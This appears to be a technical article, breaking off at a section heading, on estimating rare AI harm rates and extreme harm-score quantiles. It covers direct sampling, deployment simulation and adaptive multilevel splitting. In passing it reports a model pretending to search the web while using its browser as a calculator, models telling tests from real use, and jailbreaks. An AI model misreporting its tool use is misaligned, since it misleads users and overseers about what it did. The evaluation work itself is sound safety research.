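# Estimating extreme quantiles of AI harm scores with parallel importance splitting

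## Rare harms, harm scores and the limit of direct sampling

Importance splitting, or splitting for short, is a method for estimating the probability of events too rare to turn up in an ordinary random sample. It starts with a set of random samples, replaces those furthest from the event with copies of the closest ones, and changes the copies at random. This is repeated until the whole set reaches the event, and the number of repetitions gives the estimate. Engineers use the method to estimate how often industrial systems fail, including in nuclear safety and aerospace. Researchers have begun to use it on AI models, where the samples are prompts or responses and the rare event is a harmful output.

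A test of 10,000 random queries has a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries. At a billion queries a day, the same behaviour occurs about 1,000 times daily. Large services already exceed that volume. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to Harvard (2025), and a year later OpenAI claimed over a billion active users, according to the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). How much 1,000 daily cases matter depends on the harm, since working instructions for a poison are far more dangerous than rude replies. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate such probabilities, points out that a model may run on many more inputs in deployment than in training. If so, training alone cannot make the probability low enough for a behaviour that must not happen even once.

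### Harm scores, thresholds and probabilities

We write x for one sample of the model's behaviour, which can be a prompt, a response, or both together. A judge assigns x a harm score g(x), which is higher for more harmful behaviour. The judge can be a trained classifier, a second language model with grading instructions, or a fixed rule. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules. One of its scores is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) in a response, because runaway responses waste computing time.

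The samples come from a reference distribution, which is a probability distribution over prompts, responses or both. The evaluator could use last month's user traffic, for example. A harm rate is meaningful only if the evaluator specifies the reference distribution.

For a threshold q, the exceedance probability p is the probability that a sample from the reference distribution scores above q:

p = P(g(X) > q).

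An evaluator can use this equation to find p for a known threshold q, such as the score at which a response amounts to usable help with a crime, or to find q for a given p, such as a rate that the developer is prepared to tolerate. When p is very small, q is an extreme quantile. Walter (2014) posed both problems in *Moving Particles* for industrial systems, where a single evaluation of g can take hours or even months of computing.

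For example, if a harm score has an exponential tail of rate 1, then p = e^(−q), so q = ln(1/p).

| Exceedance probability p | Threshold q | Expected cases in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 4.61 | 10,000,000 |
| 10^-3 | 6.91 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^-4 | 9.21 | 100,000 |
| 10^-6 | 13.82 | 1,000 |
| 10^-9 | 20.72 | 1 |

Each tenfold fall in p raises q by ln 10, or about 2.3. Any harm score whose distribution has no jumps can be converted to an exponential score with rate 1 by replacing each value s with −ln P(g(X) > s). The conversion preserves the order of the samples and the probability of the harmful event. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't be converted this way because many samples share the same value.

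The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one sample. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) counts harms per reply. It also notes that an AI agent working on a coding task can make hundreds of tool calls in one run. If each of 300 calls has a harm probability of 10^-6, the expected number of harms per run is 3 × 10^-4, which is 300 times the expected number per call.

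### The error of direct sampling

Direct sampling draws m independent samples from the reference distribution, counts the number k that score above the threshold, and estimates p as k/m. Each sample is harmful with probability p, so k has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). The estimate therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m.

For a rare event the useful measure is the error relative to p. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, and its square is

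CV² = (1 − p)/(mp) ≈ 1/(mp).

The relative error depends almost entirely on mp, the expected number of harmful samples. It is 10% when mp is 100 and 100% when mp is 1. At p = 10^-6, an error of 10% therefore requires 100 million samples. With one million samples, the error is 100% and there is a 37% chance (e^-1) of finding no harm.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, faced this problem even with very small models of one, two and four layers. They studied how often a model ranks one particular token as the most likely continuation of a random prompt, with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. To get reference values, they ran 2^32 samples, about 4.3 billion. By the formula above, that gives an error of about half a percent at 10^-5, but 48% at 10^-9, where only 4.3 hits are expected. The methods they compared had a budget of 2^16 model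 calls, or 65,536, which gives an expected 0.66 hits for the most common target and far fewer for the rest. They note that when p is well below 1/m, the sample average is almost always zero and cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

Observing no harm in m samples still puts an upper bound on the true probability of harm, p. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−mp). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives mp = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. If p were larger than about 3/m, at least one harm would have appeared with a probability above 95%, so 3/m is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million samples without a harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 × 10^-6 at this confidence level, or 3,000 cases per billion queries. Lowering the bound to 10^-6 takes three million such samples, and lowering it to 10^-9 takes three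 billion.

Both results assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of all harms, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/m. False alarms distort the estimate more at these rates. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, a true rate of 10^-6 is measured as 1.1 × 10^-5, and ten of every eleven flagged responses are harmless.

### Random prompts, random responses, or both

Before sampling, the evaluator has to choose what is random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick one. Deterministic decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always leads to the same response. Only the prompts then vary, and p is the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn from the prompt distribution. Wu and Hilton used deterministic decoding, as did Eshra and colleagues.

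Another option is to fix one prompt and sample the model's responses at random, which is how most chat products run. Here p describes that prompt alone. Erik Jones and colleagues call it the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They found many prompts for which it was below 1% but not zero.

In real use, people send different prompts and the model samples its replies, so the overall harm rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the prompt distribution. An average of 10^-6 can mean that one prompt in 10,000 elicits harm 1% of the time (10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6), or that one prompt in a million elicits harm every time. In either case, a model that receives a billion queries a day causes about 1,000 harms a day.

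The two models require different tests, however. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will probably look safe under deterministic decoding, because choosing the most probable token at each step seldom produces the harmful response. If responses are sampled, a user who sends that prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful response at least once. One try is enough to expose a prompt that always fails, whatever the decoding rule, but the evaluator has to find that prompt first.

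The difference also affects the error of the estimate. Evaluators often have a limited stock of prompts and draw several responses to each. With J prompts and r responses per prompt, and with π for the elicitation probability of a random prompt, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

(1/J) × [Var(π) + E(π(1 − π))/r].

Sampling 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts gives a million responses. If these were independent, the estimate of a failure probability of 10^-6 would have a coefficient of variation of 1. The actual figure is higher because responses to the same prompt share its elicitation probability. It is 1.4 if one prompt in 10,000 fails 1% of the time, and 10 if one prompt in a million always fails. In the second case, there is a 99% chance that the 10,000 prompts include no failing prompt, and extra responses per prompt add nothing. Jones and colleagues found that much of the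 risk in deployment frequently comes from the prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities, which is a reason to use a fixed sampling budget on new prompts before repeating old ones.

### Quantiles, worst cases and adversaries

An extreme quantile differs from the worst case, which is the maximum of g(x) over every possible input, however unlikely. No amount of sampling can bound that maximum. Suppose that two models behave identically except on a set of inputs with a total probability of 10^-15, where one of them does something catastrophic. A billion random samples have a 99.9999% chance of missing that set entirely. If they miss it, the evaluator gets identical results for both models and cannot use them to tell the models apart. Checking every input is also impossible. The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives roughly 10^187 different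 sequences of 40 tokens.

The highest score in a test is not a reliable estimate of the highest score in deployment. In the exponential example, the highest of m scores averages about ln m + 0.58, which is 14.4 for a test of a million samples and 21.3 for a day of ordinary traffic with a billion queries. That day's traffic will therefore almost certainly contain something worse than the worst test result. Splitting can reach much rarer quantiles than direct sampling on the same budget, but it relies on rising scores to guide the search, so they cannot lead it to a catastrophic prompt whose neighbours all look harmless.

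Adversaries raise a separate problem because they do not draw their prompts from the reference distribution. Wu and Hilton say a main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that an input that is very rare in ordinary use can become common once somebody looks for it, as happens with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If one prompt in a million always causes a harmful response, and somebody posts it on a forum so that copies of it soon make up one query in 10,000, the harm rate rises from 10^-6 to about 10^-4 with no change in the model.

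Williams and colleagues report figures that show how much a rate can depend on the prompts. OpenAI maintains a test set, Challenging Prompts, of user prompts that previously led to misbehaviour. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary traffic and in 16.9% of its replies to the challenging prompts for that category, a rate about 1,200 times as high. The rate in ordinary traffic can't be converted to the rate on challenging prompts by a fixed factor, since for extremist content the same model had a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic and 0.0% on the challenging prompts. An estimate of 10^-6 under ordinary traffic therefore applies only to ordinary traffic, and an evaluator worried about attackers needs a reference distribution that puts weight on the prompts attackers would send.

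### The resolution of deployment simulation

Tests on deployment-like prompts have improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which is direct sampling with realistic prompts. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour after release. Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated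 traffic and close to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The forecasts are informative for misbehaviours that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The remaining errors at these rates often have causes other than sampling. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the higher rate, with a sampling error of 12%. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

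At lower rates, sampling error dominates. OpenAI states that in its experiments the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier models, so a behaviour at this limit would be expected to appear about once in each model's sample. When the count is zero, Williams and colleagues avoid a forecast of exactly zero by using the smoothed estimate (k + ½)/(m + 1), where k is the number of cases in m samples. With no cases in 200,000 samples, the estimate is 2.5 × 10^-6, whether the true rate is 10^-6 or 10^-12.

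The study set a stricter requirement for new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the data. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. A type with an expected count of 20 just meets this requirement, because a Poisson variable with mean 20 has a 0.5% chance of falling below ten. In their sample of about 700,000 conversations, 20 cases correspond to a rate of 2.86 × 10^-5. The rule of three gives 4.3 × 10^-6 for the same sample, but it covers only one type and requires a judge that recognises it on its first appearance. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour just below the study's threshold would produce more than 28,000 cases daily.

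Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. To measure a rate of 10^-6 with an error of 10%, OpenAI would need 100 million simulated replies, about 77 times the 1.3 million conversations in the study. Outside researchers are even less able to measure such rates, because they have to rely on public data. The study also tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, with 100,000 prompts for each model. Finding no failures in that many prompts bounds the rate at 3 × 10^-5.

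More computing power would help only in proportion, since estimating a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the bias, which is essential for estimating the failure rate. Red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, also concentrates on likely failures, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it doesn't track how it shifts the prompt distribution. Red teamers therefore learn where and how a model fails, but can't calculate how often from their results.

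### Splitting

Splitting concentrates on likely failures while keeping track of their probability. It expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. In the exponential example, one sample in ten scores above 2.30. Of those, one in ten scores above 4.61, and after six such levels the survivors are above 13.82, where p = (1/10)^6 = 10^-6. A probability of one in ten takes few samples to estimate, provided that the evaluator can produce fresh samples above each level. Splitting does this by copying the survivors and changing the copies at random. Walter showed that in the ideal case a single sample, moved repeatedly to a random point above its last score, needs on average ln(1/p) moves to reach the event. For p = 10^-6 that is 13.8 moves, while direct sampling takes a million draws on average to produce one harmful sample. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea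 in 1951, somewhat before the mid-1950s date in Walter's history, to estimate how many particles get through a barrier that stops nearly all of them. Walter credits Au and Beck with bringing it to the estimation of rare events. Their 2001 version, subset simulation, was aimed at the failure of engineered structures and became a standard tool in reliability engineering. ARC mentions later work on neural networks by Webb and colleagues, who used a form of splitting to check the robustness of image classifiers. Eshra and colleagues have since applied Au and Beck's algorithm to twelve language models, including GPT-5.4.

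## The splitting procedure and its estimate of a small probability

To reach a rare event in stages, the evaluator chooses L levels q₁ < q₂ < …, the last of which is the threshold q. A sample that scores above one level also scores above every lower one, so the exceedance probability is a product of L factors:

p = p₁ × p₂ × …, where pⱼ = P(g(X) > qⱼ | g(X) > qⱼ₋₁) and q₀ = −∞.

Each factor is the share of the samples above one level that also get above the next. Suppose that N particles estimate each factor independently of the others. By the formula for direct sampling, factor j then has a squared coefficient of variation of (1 − pⱼ)/(Npⱼ). For large N these squares add up to the square for the whole product:

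CV² ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1/pⱼ − 1).

The product of the reciprocals 1/pⱼ is fixed at 1/p, so their sum is smallest when they are all equal. The best levels therefore make every pⱼ equal to p^(1/L), which gives CV² ≈ (L/N)(p^(−1/L) − 1). For p = 10^-6, N × CV² is 999,999 with a single level, which is direct sampling. It falls to 1,998 with two levels, 54 with six and about 20 with twenty, but stays above ln(1/p) = 13.8 however many levels are used.

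### Levels that keep a fixed fraction

The evaluator can't place these levels in advance, because their positions depend on the tail that the run has to measure. Adaptive methods set the levels during the run, from the particles' scores. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for one method, which keeps a fixed fraction p₀ of the particles at every level. The paper suggests 3/4 as a typical value of p₀, while users of subset simulation usually choose 1/10.

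As an example, consider an exponential harm score with a target of p = 10^-6, 1,400 particles and p₀ = 1/10. The evaluator draws the particles from the reference distribution, scores them, and sets the first level so that the 140 highest scores lie above it. This level will be close to 2.30, with a random error of about 0.08. The evaluator then replaces the other 1,260 particles with copies of randomly chosen survivors and changes the copies with a transition kernel, rejecting any change that takes a score back below the level. The new population represents the reference distribution restricted to scores above 2.30, and its own top 140 particles determine the next level, near 4.61. The run ends when the next level would pass q. If ℓ levels are complete by then and a share r of the particles scores above q, the estimate of p is p₀^ℓ × r.

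### Removing only the lowest particle

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, keep the largest fraction possible. Their algorithm removes only the lowest of the N particles at each step, so p₀ = 1 − 1/N. It runs as follows:

1. Draw N independent samples from the reference distribution and score them. Set the move count M to zero.
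2. Find the lowest score among the particles. This is the current level. If it is above q, stop.
3. Pick one of the other N − 1 particles at random and put a copy of it in place of the lowest one.
4. Apply the transition kernel to the copy T times. After each step, score the changed sample, and undo the change if the score is not above the current level.
5. Add one to M and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 together make one move. When the run stops, the estimate is

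p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M.

Suppose a run has four particles, the harm score is exponential and the threshold is 2.30, so that p = 0.1. The particles start with scores of 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.6. The first level is the lowest score, 0.3, and the evaluator replaces that particle with one that scores above 0.3, say 1.7. The next level is 0.9, and the run continues until all four particles score above 2.30. If that takes eight moves, the estimate is 0.75^8 = 0.100. Seven moves would give 0.133 and nine would give 0.075, so four particles allow only a coarse estimate.

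*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) derives the same algorithm from splitting with fixed levels by letting the gaps between levels shrink to zero. Walter instead derives it by letting each particle climb independently and adding up the moves, so several processors can share the work.

### The distribution of the number of moves

Guyader and colleagues derived the exact distribution of M under two ideal conditions. Each new particle must be an exact, independent draw from the reference distribution restricted to scores above the current level, and the harm score must have a continuous distribution function, so that no two particles tie. Copying a particle and changing it T times meets the first condition only approximately. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) showed in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the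 second condition has to hold only below the threshold q. The result therefore still holds if a judge gives the same maximum score to every response above q, but ties below q need special treatment.

The proof uses the converted scores −ln P(g(X) > s), which are exponential with rate 1. On this scale, the threshold is ln(1/p). The evaluator doesn't need to calculate the converted scores because the algorithm uses only the order of the particles.

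An exponential variable with rate 1 is memoryless. If it exceeds t, the probability that it also exceeds t + u is e^(−(t+u))/e^(−t) = e^(−u), so its excess over t is again exponential with rate 1.

At the start of the run, the N converted scores are independent exponential variables. They all exceed t with probability (e^(−t))^N = e^(−Nt), so the lowest score, which is the first level, is exponential with rate N and mean 1/N.

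After the first move, the N − 1 particles that stayed in place all lie above the first level. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, their excesses over that level are independent and exponential with rate 1. The new particle is an exact draw from above the level, so its excess has the same distribution. The population is now distributed like the starting population, shifted up by the first level. The gap between the first and second levels is therefore also exponential with rate N and independent of the first gap, and the same argument applies after every later move.

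Points on a line with independent exponential gaps of rate N form a Poisson process of rate N, so the number of points in an interval of length t has a Poisson distribution with mean Nt. The procedure makes one move for each level below the threshold, so M counts the points between 0 and ln(1/p). M therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), whatever the harm score and the reference distribution. Walter checked this with chi-squared tests on engineering examples, using a burn-in of T = 20 in place of exact sampling, and found that the Poisson distribution fitted well even for small populations.

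### The estimate, its variance and its confidence interval

If M has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the average of z^M for any number z is the sum over i of e^(−λ)(λz)^i/i!, which equals e^(λ(z − 1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N and λ = N ln(1/p) makes the exponent −ln(1/p), so the average of p̂ is exactly p, and the estimate is unbiased, for every N ≥ 2. Walter also considers exp(−M/N), which looks more natural but is slightly too high on average, by about 0.5% for p = 10^-6 and N = 1,400.

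The variance follows from the same formula with z = (1 − 1/N)². The exponent is then N ln(1/p) × (−2/N + 1/N²), so the average of p̂² is p² × p^(−1/N). Subtracting p² gives

Var(p̂) = p²(p^(−1/N) − 1), and CV² = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N.

This is the limit the factorisation approached as the number of levels grew. Walter points out that it almost attains the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate calculated from M can have.

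The error is roughly symmetric on the log scale. Since ln p̂ is close to −M/N, and a Poisson variable with a large mean is nearly normal, ln p̂ is approximately normal with mean ln p and variance ln(1/p)/N. Guyader and colleagues solve this for the values of p that are compatible with the observed estimate. With c = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits of the interval are

p̂ × exp(−c²/(2N) ± c√((ln(1/p̂) + c²/(4N))/N)).

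For large N, the terms in c² hardly matter, and the interval is approximately p̂ × exp(±1.96√(ln(1/p̂)/N)). It accounts only for the randomness of M under the ideal conditions, not for errors from a kernel that fails to produce independent particles.

With N = 1,400 and p = 10^-6, a run takes about 19,340 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 139. The estimate of p has a coefficient of variation of 10.0%. For an estimate of 10^-6, the 95% interval is 0.82 × 10^-6 to 1.21 × 10^-6. Each move takes 20 kernel steps, and each step requires one call to the model and one score from the judge. Including the 1,400 initial samples, a run therefore needs about 388,000 model calls on average, compared with about 10^8 for direct sampling with the same error. Estimating p to within a factor of two takes only about 110 particles and 31,000 calls.

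Guyader and colleagues tested the formulas on a digital watermarking problem with a known answer, in which a detector must almost never flag a file that carries no watermark. They represented a file by 20 independent Gaussian variables and scored it by the absolute cosine of its angle to a secret direction. A score above 0.95 has a probability of 4.7 × 10^-11. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several population sizes up to 5,000, with T = 20, and the spread of the estimates agreed closely with the formula, even with ten particles. At N = 5,000 the formula gives an error of 7% for about 2.4 million calls, while direct sampling would need about 4.5 trillion for the same error. They call this an extremely regular case and acknowledge that the method will do less well on others. A smooth score of Gaussian inputs is much easier to raise step by step than a harm score over prompts.

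### The break-even against direct sampling

For less rare events, splitting can cost more than it saves. To reach a coefficient of variation δ, it needs about ln(1/p)/δ² particles. Each of them costs one initial call and, on average, ln(1/p) moves of T calls. Direct sampling needs (1 − p)/(pδ²) calls. The factor 1/δ² cancels, so splitting is cheaper when

ln(1/p) + T(ln(1/p))² < (1 − p)/p.

The required precision makes no difference to the choice. The table gives the cost of a 10% error with T = 20.

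| Exceedance probability p | Particles | Calls with splitting | Calls with direct sampling | Direct sampling ÷ splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 463 | 43,000 | 9,900 | 0.23 |
| 10^-3 | 695 | 97,000 | 99,900 | 1.03 |
| 10^-4 | 926 | 171,000 | 1 million | 5.8 |
| 10^-6 | 1,389 | 385,000 | 100 million | 260 |
| 10^-9 | 2,083 | 865,000 | 100 billion | 116,000 |

At p = 10^-2, each particle needs 4.6 moves on average, or 92 model calls, to reach an event that direct sampling produces once in 100 calls. Direct samples are also independent, so they give a more precise estimate for the same number of calls. For equal precision, the two methods need the same number of calls at a p of about 10^-3, the value that Walter gives for T = 20. Below that, the number of calls grows like 1/p for direct sampling but only like the square of ln(1/p) for splitting. Lowering p from 10^-6 to 10^-9 multiplies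 the calls by 1,000 for direct sampling and by 2.2 for splitting.

The break-even point depends on the burn-in, T. If one call were enough to produce an exact new particle, splitting would be more efficient for any p below about one in six. The break-even point is near 1.2 × 10^-4 with T = 100 and near 7 × 10^-6 with T = 1,000. With T = 1,000, splitting would be only five times as efficient at p = 10^-6. Guyader and colleagues also count the work of keeping the particles sorted, and they calculate that for N = 200 splitting is more efficient when p is below 10^-4. Sorting adds negligible work when each call runs a large language model.

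### The variance with fixed fractions

A method that keeps a fraction p₀ at each level needs about ln p/ln p₀ levels, and each adds (1 − p₀)/(Np₀) to the squared coefficient of variation. Walter uses this to compare the methods at equal precision, charging T calls for every new particle in both. Relative to the lowest-particle algorithm, a fixed fraction then takes (1 − p₀)²/(p₀(ln p₀)²) times as many calls. For p = 10^-6 the results are:

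| Fraction kept at each level | Levels | CV with 1,400 particles | Relative calls for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6 | 19.6% | 1.53 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 11.9% | 1.04 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 10.7% | 1.01 |
| 1 − 1/1,400 | about 19,340 | 10.0% | 1 |

The figure of 1.53 is a little high for this target. The sixth level coincides with the threshold, so some runs need only five rounds of new particles, and their ratio is about 1.3. The comparison also assumes that new particles are independent. Au and Beck keep every state of the Markov chains that generate their samples, which saves calls but leaves the samples correlated. This multiplies the variance by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation.

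The lowest-particle algorithm improves greatly on subset simulation when one particle in ten survives, but very little when three in four do. In the watermarking problem, Guyader and colleagues compared their method with subset simulation at a fixed fraction of 3/4, and the fixed fraction's standard error was only 8% larger. (The constants they print, 1.66 and 1.58, are the logarithms of the actual values, 5.25 and 4.88.) A more practical difference is that their error formula was accurate from ten particles upwards, whereas the formula for the fixed fraction needed around 500. The lowest-particle algorithm therefore gives a more trustworthy confidence interval when the budget is small.

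The evaluator can also remove a fixed number b of particles at each step, so that b moves can run in parallel. Bréhier and colleagues proved that b = 1 gives the lowest variance and requires the least total computation when N is large, but a larger b does only slightly worse. By their formula, removing 100 of 1,400 particles at a time increases the computation needed for a given precision by less than 1% at p = 10^-6. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) proves that the normal approximation also holds for any fixed b.

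### The bias from adaptive levels

If the evaluator fixes the levels before the run, the product of the observed shares is an unbiased estimate of p for any number of particles. A short burn-in does not bias the estimate as long as the kernel leaves the restricted reference distribution unchanged, because slow mixing then adds only variance. With fixed levels, however, the estimate is zero if no particle gets above the next level. If each particle independently has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, this happens at each level 35% of the time with ten particles and practically never with 1,400. An evaluator can find suitable levels with an adaptive pilot run and then keep them fixed in a fresh run.

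Adaptive levels depend on the same particles that supply the estimate, which can bias it. Cérou, del Moral and colleagues proposed a fixed-fraction method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*. According to Guyader and colleagues, its estimate has an average of p plus an error proportional to 1/N. The error comes from the particle whose score defines the level. This particle sits exactly on the boundary, so it is not a random draw from the region above. If the run keeps it as a survivor, each level adds an upward relative bias of about (1 − p₀)/(Np₀). The total is roughly the square of the estimate's coefficient of variation. With p₀ = 3/4, N = 1,400 and p = 10^-6, the bias is 1.1%, compared with a random error of 10.7%.

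The bias is therefore minor unless N is very small. Cérou and Guyader also proved that, for large N, a run with adaptive levels has the same variance as a run with fixed levels in the best possible positions. Their proof allows a transition kernel to generate the particles, so it does not require exact sampling.

Discarding the boundary particle as well removes the bias under the ideal conditions. Suppose each step discards the b lowest particles and sets the level at the highest discarded score. Let S be the probability that a random sample scores above this level. The probability that remains to be estimated is p/S. S varies from run to run, but the average of 1/S is exactly N/(N − b), so multiplying by 1 − b/N gives p again on average. Bréhier and colleagues used this to prove that their estimate is unbiased for every b. The estimate is (1 − b/N) raised to the number of steps, times the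 share of particles above q at the end. The last factor accounts for the particles, fewer than b, that may still be below q when the run stops. With b = 1 it equals 1, and the formula reduces to (1 − 1/N)^M.

With a finite burn-in, new particles are neither exact draws nor independent of the ones they came from, so the proof for the ideal case no longer applies. A stronger result holds for samples generated step by step, such as the path of a molecule or a response that a language model writes token by token. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that copies a path up to the point where it first passes the current level, then continues it with fresh random numbers, so no burn-in is needed. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, any number removed per step and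 any function that ranks the paths, provided the program handles ties correctly. The result does not extend to changing complete prompts with a transition kernel, where a finite T leaves some bias that shrinks as T grows.

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in almost every run. Suppose an event of probability 10^-6 can happen by two routes. One contributes 10^-8 and appears in every run. The other contributes the remaining 99 × 10^-8 but appears in only one run in 100, and that run gives an estimate of about 10^-4. The average over many runs is 10^-6, but 99 runs in 100 give 10^-8. Someone who does 20 runs has an 82% chance of seeing only the low value, with close agreement between the runs. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias" and saw it in their experiments, where confidence intervals from different ranking functions did not overlap until they had averaged enough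 runs. Because the true average is the same for every ranking function, they recommend comparing estimates from several.

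## Estimating the quantile of the harm score

Sometimes the evaluator knows the tolerable rate of harm but not the corresponding score, and so has to fix p and find q. Makers of watermark detectors face this problem. According to Guyader and colleagues, the standards group for DVD copy protection asked in 1997 for at most one false alarm in 400 hours. At one decision every ten seconds, that is a probability of about 7 × 10^-6 per decision, and the manufacturer has to find the detection threshold that achieves it. An AI developer has the same problem when setting a monitor's alarm threshold. If staff can review 1,000 out of a billion responses a day, the threshold should be the score that one response in a million exceeds. Walter (2014), in *Simulation d'événements rares*, describes finding q for a given failure probability as setting a safety standard.

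### From a number of moves to a score

Call the score of the particle that move number m replaces level m, or qₘ. Under the ideal conditions, the levels form a Poisson process of rate N on the converted scale, so level m has an average converted score of m/N. The quantile q has a converted score of ln(1/p). The level that comes closest to it on average is therefore number

m = N ln(1/p), rounded up.

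The evaluator runs the algorithm until it reaches this level and reads off the harm score. With N = 1,400 and p = 10^-6, m is 19,342. The number of moves is fixed and the final level is random, unlike when estimating a probability, where the threshold is fixed and the number of moves is random. The evaluator therefore knows in advance that the run will take about 388,000 model calls with T = 20.

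Guyader and colleagues were the first to estimate quantiles by splitting. They used a single level, number ln p/ln(1 − 1/N) rounded up, which is 19,335 in the example. Walter instead averages two levels:

q̂ = ½(qₘ₋₁ + qₘ).

The quantile q lies between two successive levels. On the converted scale, its distances to the level below and the level above are independent and approximately exponential with mean 1/N, so the errors of the levels' midpoint are symmetric around zero. If the evaluator knew which two levels enclose q, the midpoint would typically miss it by only 0.0005 in the running example. But the number of levels below q varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 139, and the evaluator has to use its average instead, which causes almost all of the estimate's error. Averaging more levels would not help, since Walter proves that neighbouring levels become perfectly correlated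 as N grows.

### The variance and its factors

On the converted scale, level m is the sum of m independent gaps, each with variance 1/N². Its variance is therefore m/N², or about ln(1/p)/N. To return to the harm score's own units, let f be the density of the harm score, so that f(q) is the share of samples per unit of score near q. The converted score −ln P(g(X) > s) rises by f(q)/p per unit of harm score at q. Dividing the error by this slope shows that for large N the estimate is approximately normal, with variance

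Var(q̂) ≈ −p² ln p/(N f(q)²) = (p/f(q))² × ln(1/p)/N.

The factor ln(1/p)/N is the squared coefficient of variation of the probability estimate from the previous section. It grows with ln(1/p) because a rarer target takes more moves, each of which adds randomness, and it shrinks as the number of particles grows. The other factor, p/f(q), is roughly how far the score has to rise for the exceedance probability to fall by a factor of e. The standard error of the quantile is this distance times the coefficient of variation of the probability estimate.

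For the exponential score, f(q) = p, so the length is 1. The true quantile is 13.82, and the standard error of the estimate is √(13.82/1,400), or about 0.10.

Dong and Nakayama show in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo* that many other sampling methods have a variance of the same form, the variance of the estimated probability at q divided by f(q)². The division arises because an estimated exceedance curve that is too high by a small δ near q falls to p at a score that is too high by about δ/f(q). The density f(q) depends only on the score's distribution, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two methods. Direct sampling has a variance of p(1 − p)/(N f(q)²), so at p = 10^-6 it needs about 72,000 times as many samples as splitting needs particles for the same variance. After counting the model calls used by the moves, splitting reduces model calls by a factor of about 260,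 the same as for probabilities.

### The bias

Walter also bounds the bias of the averaged estimate. Ignoring terms that vanish faster than 1/N, it lies between the two values of

(p/(N f(q))) × [−½ ln(1/p) × (1 + p f′(q)/f(q)²) ± ½],

where f′(q), the slope of the density, is negative in an ordinary tail. (Walter's general formula has a plus sign before the first term, but the proof and the bounds for exponential tails require a minus.) The ±½ comes from rounding m to a whole number. The first term comes from the curvature of the tail and is zero for an exponential score. In the running example the bias is therefore at most 1/(2N), or 0.0004, which is negligible beside a standard error of 0.10.

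The corresponding bounds from Guyader and colleagues put the bias of their single level between −0.0056 and −0.0035, which is larger but still harmless. The difference matters for very small populations. With ten particles, the same formulas give a bias between −0.8 and −0.5 for the single level and at most 0.05 in either direction for the average. The standard error is 1.2.

### An interval from two ranked levels

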